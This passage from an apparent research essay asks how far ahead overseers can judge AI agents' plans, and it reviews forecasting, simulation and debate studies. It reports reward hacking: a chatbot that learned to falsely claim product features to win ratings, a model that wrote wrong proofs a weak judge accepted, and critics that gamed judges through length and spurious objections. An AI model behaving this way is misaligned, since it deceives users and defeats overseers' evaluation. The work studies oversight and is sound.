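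Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder, regardless of how good its forecasts were. A simpler possible explanation is that the assistant kept people from making very large errors. Participants could enter any number, and some groups' forecasts differed by up to three orders of magnitude before the researchers trimmed the extremes. An assistant that is wrong by a factor of six can still keep someone from being wrong by a factor of a thousand. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

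One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), also distorts the comparison. Many participants may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The true figure is enormous, and people with the overconfident assistant came closer to it because their median answer was five orders of magnitude higher than the others'. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. One would expect that order if good advice helps more than bad advice, but the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated.

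The control group had an AI assistant too, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of AI over no AI. It also cannot show how the benefit changes with the time between forecast and outcome, because all six answers became known at about the same time, a little over five weeks after the forecasts.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and people may now make worse forecasts with an AI system than the system makes alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) studied 77 people working in teams of three on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had an AI model and some did not, and the four models also forecast alone. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering "50%" would score 25.

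| Who forecast | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI models alone | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, barely better than working without it and far worse than copying the model exactly. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered "50%" every time. This is a small pilot, and Ming sorted people into the three styles only after seeing how they worked. The nine who did best were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong, so teaching other people their style might not produce the same scores.

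People can still contribute if their mistakes differ from the AI's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and models beat groups of only people or only models. The people were individually less accurate but more varied. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that this variety could shrink if everyone privately consults the same system. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for such a loss in their experiment and did not consistently find one.

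When deciding what to approve, an overseer could adopt the AI's forecast. The foresight horizon would then be the AI's, whether or not the overseer's own forecasting had improved. Doing this safely depends on whether the overseer can tell when the forecast is wrong, which is a separate problem.

### From one month to twelve

Suppose the overseer's forecast of the subscription's profit starts off wrong by 3 units because the sales figures are out of date. The error then grows by 1 unit a month, partly because the overseer has misjudged the renewal rate. Approval stops being useful when the error reaches 8 units, so the horizon is 5 months.

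A news and sales monitor cuts the starting error from 3 to 1 but doesn't change its growth, while a better model of renewals halves the growth but leaves the starting error at 3.

| | Error at 1 month | Error at 12 months | Foresight horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4 | 15 | 5 months |
| News and sales monitor | 2 | 13 | 7 months |
| Renewal model | 3.5 | 9 | 10 months |

Anyone who chose between the monitor and the renewal model on short-range accuracy would choose the wrong one. The renewal model doubles the horizon, while the monitor adds two months. In a one-month test, however, the monitor halves the error and the renewal model appears to offer little benefit.

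Much of what AI forecasters do well resembles what the monitor does. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes its system reading Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents and following Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Such research provides more information about the present, which may help less as forecasts look further ahead. But the same forecaster thinks AI's great advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. That could also improve estimates of how fast things change.

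Few studies measure how forecasting accuracy changes with the time left before the answer, and most of those cover short periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plots this for AI models and markets on prediction-market questions. Some models beat the market when the answer was further off but lost to it near the end, when traders absorbed breaking news faster. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests the models' strength comes from something other than the latest news. But the plot's shortest interval is the final three hours, and it compares the models with a market rather than with an unassisted overseer.

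Comparing forecasts even a day earlier can change which model looks best. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests AI forecasts of economic statistics shortly before their release. When the researchers moved the comparison back to one day before release, the top two models changed places and another model fell below a simple statistical baseline.

For predictions further ahead, information about the future tends to be more useful than information about the present. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an example from the electricity grid, where a weather forecast improved one standard machine-learning model's score by 4.2% for outages predicted 3 hours ahead and by 9.8% for those predicted 12 hours ahead.

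The closest match to the subscription is *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026), which covers 966 companies over one to four quarters. Every method's error grew with the delay. A model that also forecast customer behaviour, such as sign-ups and repeat purchases, kept its lead throughout, while a standard neural network deteriorated notably faster. So two tools can both predict the next quarter adequately but have quite different horizons. The test period ended in February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted sales, so it did not include the kind of shock that can end a horizon early.

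None of these studies compared overseers with and without AI help at several delays. The best evidence that skill can extend a horizon comes from human forecasters. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If an AI system matched superforecasters at every delay, and an ordinary overseer adopted its forecasts, the overseer might be able to judge about five times as far ahead on similar questions. But the claims that AI systems match superforecasters rest mostly on questions that resolve within weeks or a few months.

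There are reasons to expect some of the advantage to disappear over years. Long-range forecasters get little feedback, and habits that work at short range can mislead them later. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the rule "things will change more slowly than you think", which is useful for next month but may be wrong for the next decade. Forecasts of AI itself may already show the problem. The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, perhaps because starting from the historical average works badly when a field changes this fast. (The same blog post says some experts see only one large correlated miss, which could easily reverse.)

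Superforecasters may also be a less demanding standard at long range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, on 38 forecasts from 2022 that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists in the relevant subjects. A business that already employs someone who knows its customers well might therefore gain less from superforecaster-level advice about the next three years than contest results suggest. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

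### Why good long-range tests are scarce

Researchers can test an AI system's forecasting without waiting for events to unfold by running a backtest, in which they ask it about a past event, such as who will win an election that is already over, and score its answer immediately. But the answer may leak, either because the model learned the result in training or because its search tool returns an article written afterwards. Telling the model to ignore the result does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a study in which models given this kind of instruction had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that had not learned the outcomes.

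Small leaks matter because the claimed advantages are small. One system that *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. It led only after its developers statistically corrected its probabilities but not the crowd's, and the result did not hold on different questions. The more careful *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for superforecasters, with leaked information in an estimated 1.65% of search results. A live test on 64 markets over eleven days was too small to distinguish the system from the market consensus.

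Long delays make the problem worse. To backtest a twelve-month forecast honestly, researchers need a model whose training data ended at least a year before the answer became known. Any such model is at least a year behind the information available now. If they use the newest model instead, they have to wait a year for the answer, and by then developers will have replaced it. Either way, a clean test of year-long foresight describes an old system. (An old system can still be informative, because an improvement over an even older one at the same delay would show which way the horizon is moving.)

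Live contests avoid leakage, but their early results come from questions that resolve quickly. In March 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, and that these were mostly dataset questions with the shortest delays. A new model can therefore be judged good at forecasting after only a few weeks of predicting share prices and temperatures.

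Scoring questions as soon as they resolve can also favour the wrong forecaster. If 100 questions ask "Will this happen by the end of the year?" and 10 will end in "yes", perhaps three of the events will have happened after a month. The other 97 questions remain open because there is still time. On the three resolved questions, a forecaster who said "90%" to everything scores better than one who said "10%", but the order reverses once all 100 have resolved. Organizers can prevent this by scoring all the questions at a fixed date, but then they have to wait until that date.

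AI forecasting tools will answer questions at any range. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, such as the large number of viruses that cause colds and the slow pace of drug approval. But nobody can score that forecast for 14 years, and an overseer who receives one like it can judge it only by the system's record on much shorter-range questions.

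### Forecasting the effect of an action

Contest questions are mostly about whether an event will occur. An overseer approving actions has to judge which one will work better, and a few studies come closer to testing that.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested AI models and people on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The forecasters read anonymous 500-word summaries of two projects and picked the one they expected to raise more. Each model compared every pair in both orders. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked 79% of pairs correctly. The best of three MBA-trained investors ranked 67% correctly, and the combined judgement of 346 managers reached 56%, which is not reliably better than chance. No combination of human and AI rankings that the researchers tried beat the best model alone.

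This is good news for approval because the models had only descriptions of the proposals to go on, whereas in the Twitter study information about content predicted almost nothing. Leakage was impossible because the projects' outcomes did not exist yet. But some projects raised many times more than others, and telling them apart is easier than choosing between two prices for one product. There were only three investors, and the best model's lead over the best of them fell just short of the usual statistical threshold. The forecasts also covered a short period, because the researchers chose the projects closest to their deadlines. Models with strong general scores did not always do well (Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI field), so an overseer would have to test a tool on the decisions at hand.

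Predicting what an action will change is still a different task from picking the project that will raise more, and experienced people find it hard. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions by 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology. They were forecasting the results of a randomized trial of whether access to AI models helps novices with laboratory biology. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices without AI to complete three core tasks, and 7% did. The models also helped less than most forecasters expected, so an overseer who shared their view would have approved buying AI access for a benefit that was mostly absent. Some evidence suggests that combining human and AI predictions could help with questions of this kind. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026)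 notes that Hewitt and colleagues, in a 2024 study of experimental results, found that each contained information the other lacked.

Researchers can also ask an AI system for conditional forecasts, such as next year's profit if the business launches the subscription and if it does not. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tried conditional questions about a year earlier, and the AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. They declined to guess whether the systems had passed the average smart person, and were preparing a benchmark to find out.

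A correct conditional forecast can still mislead an overseer. For example, businesses may tend to launch cheap subscriptions when their sales are already falling. The forecast "profit will be lower if the business launches a subscription" could then be correct even though the subscription raises profit, because a launch is evidence of falling sales. The overseer needs a causal forecast, which compares launching with not launching in the same business under the same conditions.

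Overseers could try to estimate a decision's effect by asking for many conditional forecasts that hold other facts fixed, for example comparing a launch with falling sales to no launch with falling sales. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten says at least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The result also depends on someone identifying the facts that matter.

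Causal forecasts are hard to score because researchers can't observe what happens both with and without a given decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. A player can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so the researchers can compare the effect of the change with the AI's prediction.

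## What does simulating an action's consequences add?

The owner of the subscription business can't reload the year as a Freeciv player can, but could simulate it twice, once with the new plan and once without. Each run, which researchers call a rollout, starts from a candidate action and works out what happens step by step until the effects appear. It shows the owner how the result comes about as well as the result itself, while a forecast gives a number, such as next year's profit.

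### Two versions of one year

Suppose the business has 1,000 customers who each pay $20 a month and cost nothing to serve. As many join as leave, so it takes in $20,000 every month. The agent proposes adding a $12-a-month plan. The owner copies the current state of the business into the simulator twice. Prices stay the same in one copy, the new plan launches in the other, and the simulator advances both a month at a time. Under its rules, 300 customers immediately switch to the cheaper plan, which then gains a net 50 customers a month.

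| Month | On the $20 plan | On the $12 plan | Monthly income | Compared with current prices | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | $17,600 | −$2,400 | −$2,400 |
| 3 | 700 | 400 | $18,800 | −$1,200 | −$5,400 |
| 5 | 700 | 500 | $20,000 | 0 | −$6,000 |
| 9 | 700 | 700 | $22,400 | +$2,400 | 0 |
| 12 | 700 | 850 | $24,200 | +$4,200 | +$10,800 |

A forecast might give only the final gain of $10,800. The rollout also shows that the business has to survive being $6,000 behind, and that about 400 people should be on the new plan by month 3 if things are going well. The owner can also change a rule and run it again. With 30 new customers a month instead of 50, the plan loses $5,040 over the year, and it breaks even at about 36 a month. So the owner knows to investigate the number of new customers before approving anything.

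A more realistic simulator would add chance events and run the year many times. The owner can give both copies the same events, such as a recession, so that their effects cancel out in the comparison between the plans.

Simulation also helps separate the effect of a cheap plan from the falling sales that may have led a business to launch it. The owner chooses which of two identical simulations gets the plan, so the launch is not evidence that sales were already falling. This works only if the simulator's rules describe causes. A language model trained on many accounts of failing businesses with cheap plans may still make the simulated customers leave, because customers usually leave in those accounts.

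Under Farquhar and colleagues' rule, approval can't depend on the real results of the agent's action. A simulated rollout comes before the action, so the rule as worded allows it, but an agent might still learn to propose actions that the simulator overrates.

### How errors build up

Each step of a rollout starts from the state that the previous step produced, so a mistake in March becomes part of the simulator's picture of April. Suppose that a step starting from a correct state departs from reality with probability at most ε. The rollout can end in a wrong state only if it departs at some step, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. After T steps, therefore,

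probability that the end state is wrong ≤ Tε.

An overseer who tolerates a 10% chance of a wrong end state can simulate 10 steps if ε is 1%, and 100 steps if ε is 0.1%. Simulating a year in monthly steps requires an ε of about 0.8%, and doing so in daily steps requires about 0.03%. Larger steps give the simulator fewer chances to go wrong, though each is harder to get right. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, describes designs that exploit this by making long-range predictions in a few large steps.

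The bound is a worst case. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 63%, compared with the bound's 100%. Some errors also correct themselves, as when a simulated customer cancels a month too early, and a simulation that gets an end state wrong may still rank the two plans correctly.

However, the bound limits only how often the simulation goes wrong, not by how much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the error, crediting Asadi and colleagues (2018). If each step adds an error of at most ε (now a distance rather than a probability) and can multiply existing errors by L, the error after H steps can grow roughly like

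ε × L^H / (L − 1).

Errors can compound here too when L is above 1. With L = 2, ten steps can make a small error about a thousand times as large. If each step shrinks existing errors instead, the total error stays bounded however long the rollout runs.

Both patterns appear in tests. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four learned simulators of simple physical systems. One of them, MoSim, had relatively low error over short periods, but its error grew exponentially in longer rollouts, while the errors of the other three changed much less. As with the sales monitor and the renewal model, short-range accuracy was a poor guide to long-range accuracy. On a task with a spinning object, error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

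*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers planted a false fact in a simulator's state. When the simulator worked step by step, it kept carrying the false fact forward. The effect faded in a version that reasoned to the later state without feeding its own predicted states back in, and this version was also more accurate at long range. However, it does not provide the intermediate states that an overseer would need to check each month.

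Another remedy is to restart the simulation regularly from real observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among several useful measures, none of which eliminates the problem. Restarting from actual sales figures after the launch would help the owner judge later proposals, but not the launch itself.

Measuring ε is the harder problem, because someone has to compare simulated steps with real ones from the same situation, and this business has never offered a cheap plan. Its records might show that the simulator predicts renewals at $20 very well, but that is little evidence of how well it predicts renewals at $12. An overseer who compares many proposals also faces a selection effect, because the proposal with the best simulated result is more likely than the others to be one on which the simulator is too optimistic. The average error rate therefore understates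 the risk of choosing that proposal.

### When a shorter rollout is better

Looking further ahead with an inaccurate simulator can lead to worse decisions, even when the distant effects matter. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies planners that build a model of their world from limited data and choose the plan that looks best in it. A planner that counts only immediate rewards will normally choose the same plan whatever its model predicts. A far-sighted planner could choose almost any plan depending on those predictions, so it may pick one that looks good only because of flukes in the data.

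Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. Let H be how far ahead the planner looks, H* how far ahead rewards really count, R the largest reward available in one step, and n the number of times the data show each action in each situation. (Both horizons are effective ones, since later rewards fade gradually and never stop dead.) With high probability,

loss ≤ R(H* − H) + 2RH² √(K / 2n),

where K rises with the number of plans that could come out best at horizon H. Looking further ahead shrinks the first part, which is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and increases the second, which is the cost of trusting a faulty model. More data shrinks the second part, so the best horizon lengthens as the model improves.

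Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 situations and 2 actions each, using data sets of 5 to 50 short recordings. Rewards mattered up to about 100 steps ahead, but the best planning horizon was on average much shorter for every data set size, and it grew with the data. They found a similar pattern in a game with an accurate simulator, where the planner could run only a limited number of rollouts. An intermediate depth always did best, and that depth increased as the number of rollouts rose from 5,000 to 100,000. An overseer with a perfect simulator but little computing time may therefore do better with shorter rollouts.

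In the subscription example, a rollout of less than nine months will always lead the owner to reject the plan, because the running total is still negative. Short horizons did less harm in the random problems, since each action led to one of five situations by chance and early choices probably soon stopped mattering. Jiang and colleagues chose a horizon by testing different ones on data they had set aside, and came close to the best fixed horizon at every size of data set. The owner could try the same with past price changes, if there are enough of them.

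### Showing evaluators the consequences

The experiment closest to giving an overseer a simulator is in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025). Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who rates shopping advice right after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues instead simulated the purchase and its result before collecting the rating.

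In their main setting, a chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer could not. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. A larger language model played both the simulator and the customer who gave the ratings.

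When one chatbot was trained with immediate ratings, its satisfaction score rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' true score fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained with simulated consequences, satisfaction was 0.41 but the true score was 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model ran the simulations, which made them less accurate, the true score was still 0.12.

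Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of chatbots trained in one of the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

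People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that evaluators can give a much better training signal when they see even a rough simulation of the result than when they have to imagine it. But it is weak evidence about long horizons, because the simulated consequence was usually just whether a product had a feature. In addition, the raters used during training were language models, and people only tested the finished chatbots.

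Liang and colleagues also prove that the harm from stopping the simulation after N steps shrinks exponentially as N grows, provided that later rewards count for less. The proof accounts for what a short simulation leaves out but not for the mistakes a long one adds, which is why it seems to support using the longest possible rollout, while Jiang and colleagues do not recommend doing so. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need a simulation that adapts as events unfold.

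### Simulated customers

One way to get the rule that the $12 plan gains 50 customers a month is to have a language model play the customers. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that Park's team interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

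A language model may answer like a customer without responding to a new price as a customer would. Li and Ji (2026) tested this distinction in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an earlier experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. That experiment had measured how 11 messages about climate change affected beliefs, support for policies and action. Three language models and two simple statistical models built from the human data predicted each person's responses.

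The language models and the statistical models predicted individual responses about equally well, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100 for the language models and 23 to 24 for the statistical models. The language models were off by about 9 points when estimating the effect of a message, which is the difference between seeing it and not seeing it, while the statistical models were off by about 4. Countries with more realistic simulated people were hardly more likely to have more accurate effect estimates.

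Choosing the most realistic simulator could even make predictions of an action's effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared ways of prompting the models using only data from people who had received no message, which is all an overseer would have before trying something new. The most realistic prompt increased the error in predicted effects for 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error in a message's predicted effect on action rose from 8 points to 44. One reason was that the simulated people acted too consistently on their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in one model's simulation. A simulated customer who likes the sound of a $12 plan may likewise be too ready to buy it.

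These were small models, well behind the best systems of 2026, but other tests show a similar weakness. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that simulated respondents reproduced several effects in the right direction but not consistently at the right size. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to rerun 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. This may be good enough to rank two actions if only the direction matters. It isn't enough to judge the $12 plan, because everybody expects the plan to attract customers and the decision depends on whether it attracts more than 36 a month.

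Training on past experiments might help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its answers matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before the training. But this measures realism, so Li and Ji's objection applies to it.

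It may be better to ask a model to predict the effect directly than to simulate people. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, examined 276 experiments in real settings. *The AI interviewer* reports that the predictions were about 78% accurate but weaker on complex social issues. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked how large the effects would be. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended.

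The newest model Vivalt tested, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit that expresses a change relative to how much people normally differ. Guessing the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The model's average squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 from always predicting no effect. That baseline resembles a default rule of leaving things as they are, so beating it shows that the model had useful information about what actions change. The model's ranges contained the measured effect about as often as they were meant to, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Forecasts were also better for studies with longer plans, which suggests that an overseer should ask the agent for detailed proposals.

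Vivalt and Li and Ji used different experiments and models of very different ability, so their results don't show that direct forecasts beat simulation. But a rollout's extra steps are worth adding only if they improve the forecast. If a model can estimate the plan's effect on sign-ups directly, the owner can put that estimate into a simple simulator and calculate the other results by arithmetic, which leaves fewer places for errors to enter.

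A greater danger is that the proposed action may be unlike anything in the data. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that models which predict human behaviour from descriptions of a task can fail badly under new conditions, sometimes predicting the reverse of the true relationship, and that standard checks missed the problem. If a business has only ever raised prices, a model trained on its data could fail in this way when predicting the effects of its first cheap plan.

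### Looking ahead on the web

Developers already use simulated consequences to help AI agents operate websites. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a common pattern in which an agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts how each would change the environment, and a scoring rule picks the best. An assisted overseer would do something similar before giving approval, but over a year instead of a few clicks. WebDreamer, one of the systems the paper covers, uses a language model to predict each result, and its predictions get worse as it looks further ahead.

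Simulating consequences has brought modest gains. *WebWorld* (2026) used a world model trained on web pages, which worked better than GPT-5 as the simulator. More elaborate searches through possible futures added little, and the researchers concluded that such models are more valuable for producing training data. Comparing simulated results in pairs instead of scoring each by itself did help substantially, which fits the idea that approval is easier when the overseer only has to rank actions.

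Picking the best option helps little when all the options are bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes an agent that sends the reasons for its low scores back to the part that proposes actions and asks for new proposals. An overseer could return a proposal in the same way, but each round gives the agent another chance to find an action that only looks good in simulation.

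Access to a simulator can also make decisions worse. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with access to one hesitated, overanalysed and misread the simulated results. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) offers some encouragement about longer rollouts, since robots trained in a learned simulator performed better as the rollouts got longer, within the range tested. However, a rival type of simulator produced badly corrupted predictions by step 100.

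### When the world reacts to the prediction

The case for simulation is strongest where an overseer can repeatedly test the simulator against reality. With software, the overseer can often run the proposed code in a copy of the system that will use it. Comparing the copy with the real system gives an estimate of ε, and any mismatch shows what to fix. (Whether a test run of the agent's own code counts as a real outcome is a question about the method's safety.) Engineers can likewise compare a simulated beam with a steel one under the same load, and simulating the beam does not change how the steel behaves.

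Even in software, simulation covers only some of an action's consequences. A test run can show today whether a change makes a program faster, but not whether programmers will still understand the program in three years. That depends on who the programmers are and what their employer asks of them, and no copy of the system includes that information.

Markets and institutions give an overseer far fewer chances to test. The business can't rerun a price change, and its competitors may have changed their strategy by the next one. People can also react to the prediction itself. Suppose the owner publishes a forecast of how many customers will join the $12 plan, and a rival reads it. If the forecast is above 500, the rival cuts its own prices and only 300 people join. If it is 500 or below, the rival does nothing and 700 join. Any number the owner publishes will then be wrong, however good the data,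 because the rival's response depends on it.

Other predictions come true because people believe them. If a simulator predicts that the plan will fail, the owner may spend nothing on advertising it, and it then fails. The prediction is recorded as correct, even though the plan might have succeeded with proper support. Track records in such settings can therefore overstate how well a simulator predicts the effects of actions.

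The owner can avoid the rival's reaction by keeping the forecast private. A simulator that includes the rival can then predict 700 sign-ups for a quiet launch and 300 for one with an optimistic announcement, and rank the two correctly. But if the rival uses the same simulator, it can work out roughly what the owner has seen and cut its prices anyway.

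## Can overseers check advice about a future they cannot foresee?

Suppose an AI adviser recommends the $12 plan and predicts that it will gain 50 customers a month, when the owner had expected 20. One owner asks where the 50 comes from, and the adviser replies that most people who cancelled last year gave the price as their reason. The owner confirms this in the cancellation records and concludes that a cheaper plan would win many of them back. A busier owner enters 50 in the spreadsheet without asking where it comes from.

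Both owners approve the plan, so their decisions look the same. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure called "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The owners also score the same on this measure, since both moved all the way from 20 to 50. But only the owner who checked the records learned something about the customers, and so extended the reach of human judgement. For the busy owner, the adviser has in effect become the overseer.

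The difference appears when something changes. If a rival launches a $10 plan, the owner who checked can see that people who left over price may go there instead, and can lower the estimate. The busy owner has to ask the adviser again. The busy owner also can't catch the adviser's mistakes, so all of them end up in the agent's reward. (What that does to the agent's incentives is a separate question.)

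Deferring can still be the more accurate choice, as Ming's pilot suggests. Most overseers would check some claims and defer on others, perhaps checking the cancellation records but accepting the adviser's view of what rivals will do. How far ahead human overseers can judge with assistance therefore depends on which parts of a forecast they can check.

### Judging a proposal one could not have written

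The main reason for optimism is that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with it. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to judge research proposals than to produce them. He often reads a student's proposal and thinks someone should definitely do it, although he would not have thought of it himself. He therefore expects that an agent trained on his approval could become much better at research than he is, and that approval from stronger researchers could make it better still.

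Lindner can tell from a proposal whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it, which are both facts about the present. But he has to forecast whether the project will succeed, and he may not learn the answer for years. Having someone else write the proposal doesn't make that forecast easy. The 346 managers in the Kickstarter study only had to evaluate projects, and their combined judgement was not reliably better than chance.

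Filan and Lindner also discussed move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which human players would not have chosen. Lindner thought a human expert's approval would probably have been too low for an agent to learn the move. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that commentators found it strange but didn't dismiss it. He thought some openings discovered by AI systems were harder cases, because they look bad until someone plays out about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts 200. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed its judge. That experiment would be useful, but Go is a favourable case for evaluation because its rules are fixed. A judge can work through the next ten moves on a board with more confidence than a business owner can work through the next ten months.

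Evaluation is easier than generation for only part of the advice about the subscription. Finding ten similar businesses that launched a cheap plan might take weeks, but the owner can read about the ten that the adviser found in an afternoon. The owner can also check the arithmetic showing that the plan breaks even at about 36 new customers a month. But to evaluate the adviser's answer about whether more than 36 people a month will join, the owner has to make the same forecast.

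### What a critic can find

The owner could ask a second AI system to look for faults in the adviser's case. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of help at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and based its reward on the verdict of a weaker model, the judge, which did not have the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In another version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

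Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. This problem is much worse for an overseer approving year-long plans, because the first evidence that the agent has learned to fool the judge could arrive a year late.

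The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), critics exploited the judge with spurious objections.

A critic can point to a mistake in a mathematical solution because it is on the page, and the same is true of some mistakes in forecasts. If the adviser assumed that customers on the $12 plan will renew as often as those on the $20 plan, a critic can show that no data support the assumption. But a critic can also object that a rival might cut its prices, which could be said of almost any business forecast. That objection doesn't help the owner judge how likely a price cut is. So critiques can extend the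 foresight horizon insofar as the forecast's errors come from flaws somebody could find today.

It is unclear whether critics will keep up as advisers improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models produce work that is harder to criticize, but are also better critics.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is often wrong by design. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer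 is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. The owner with a single AI adviser is therefore in that position.

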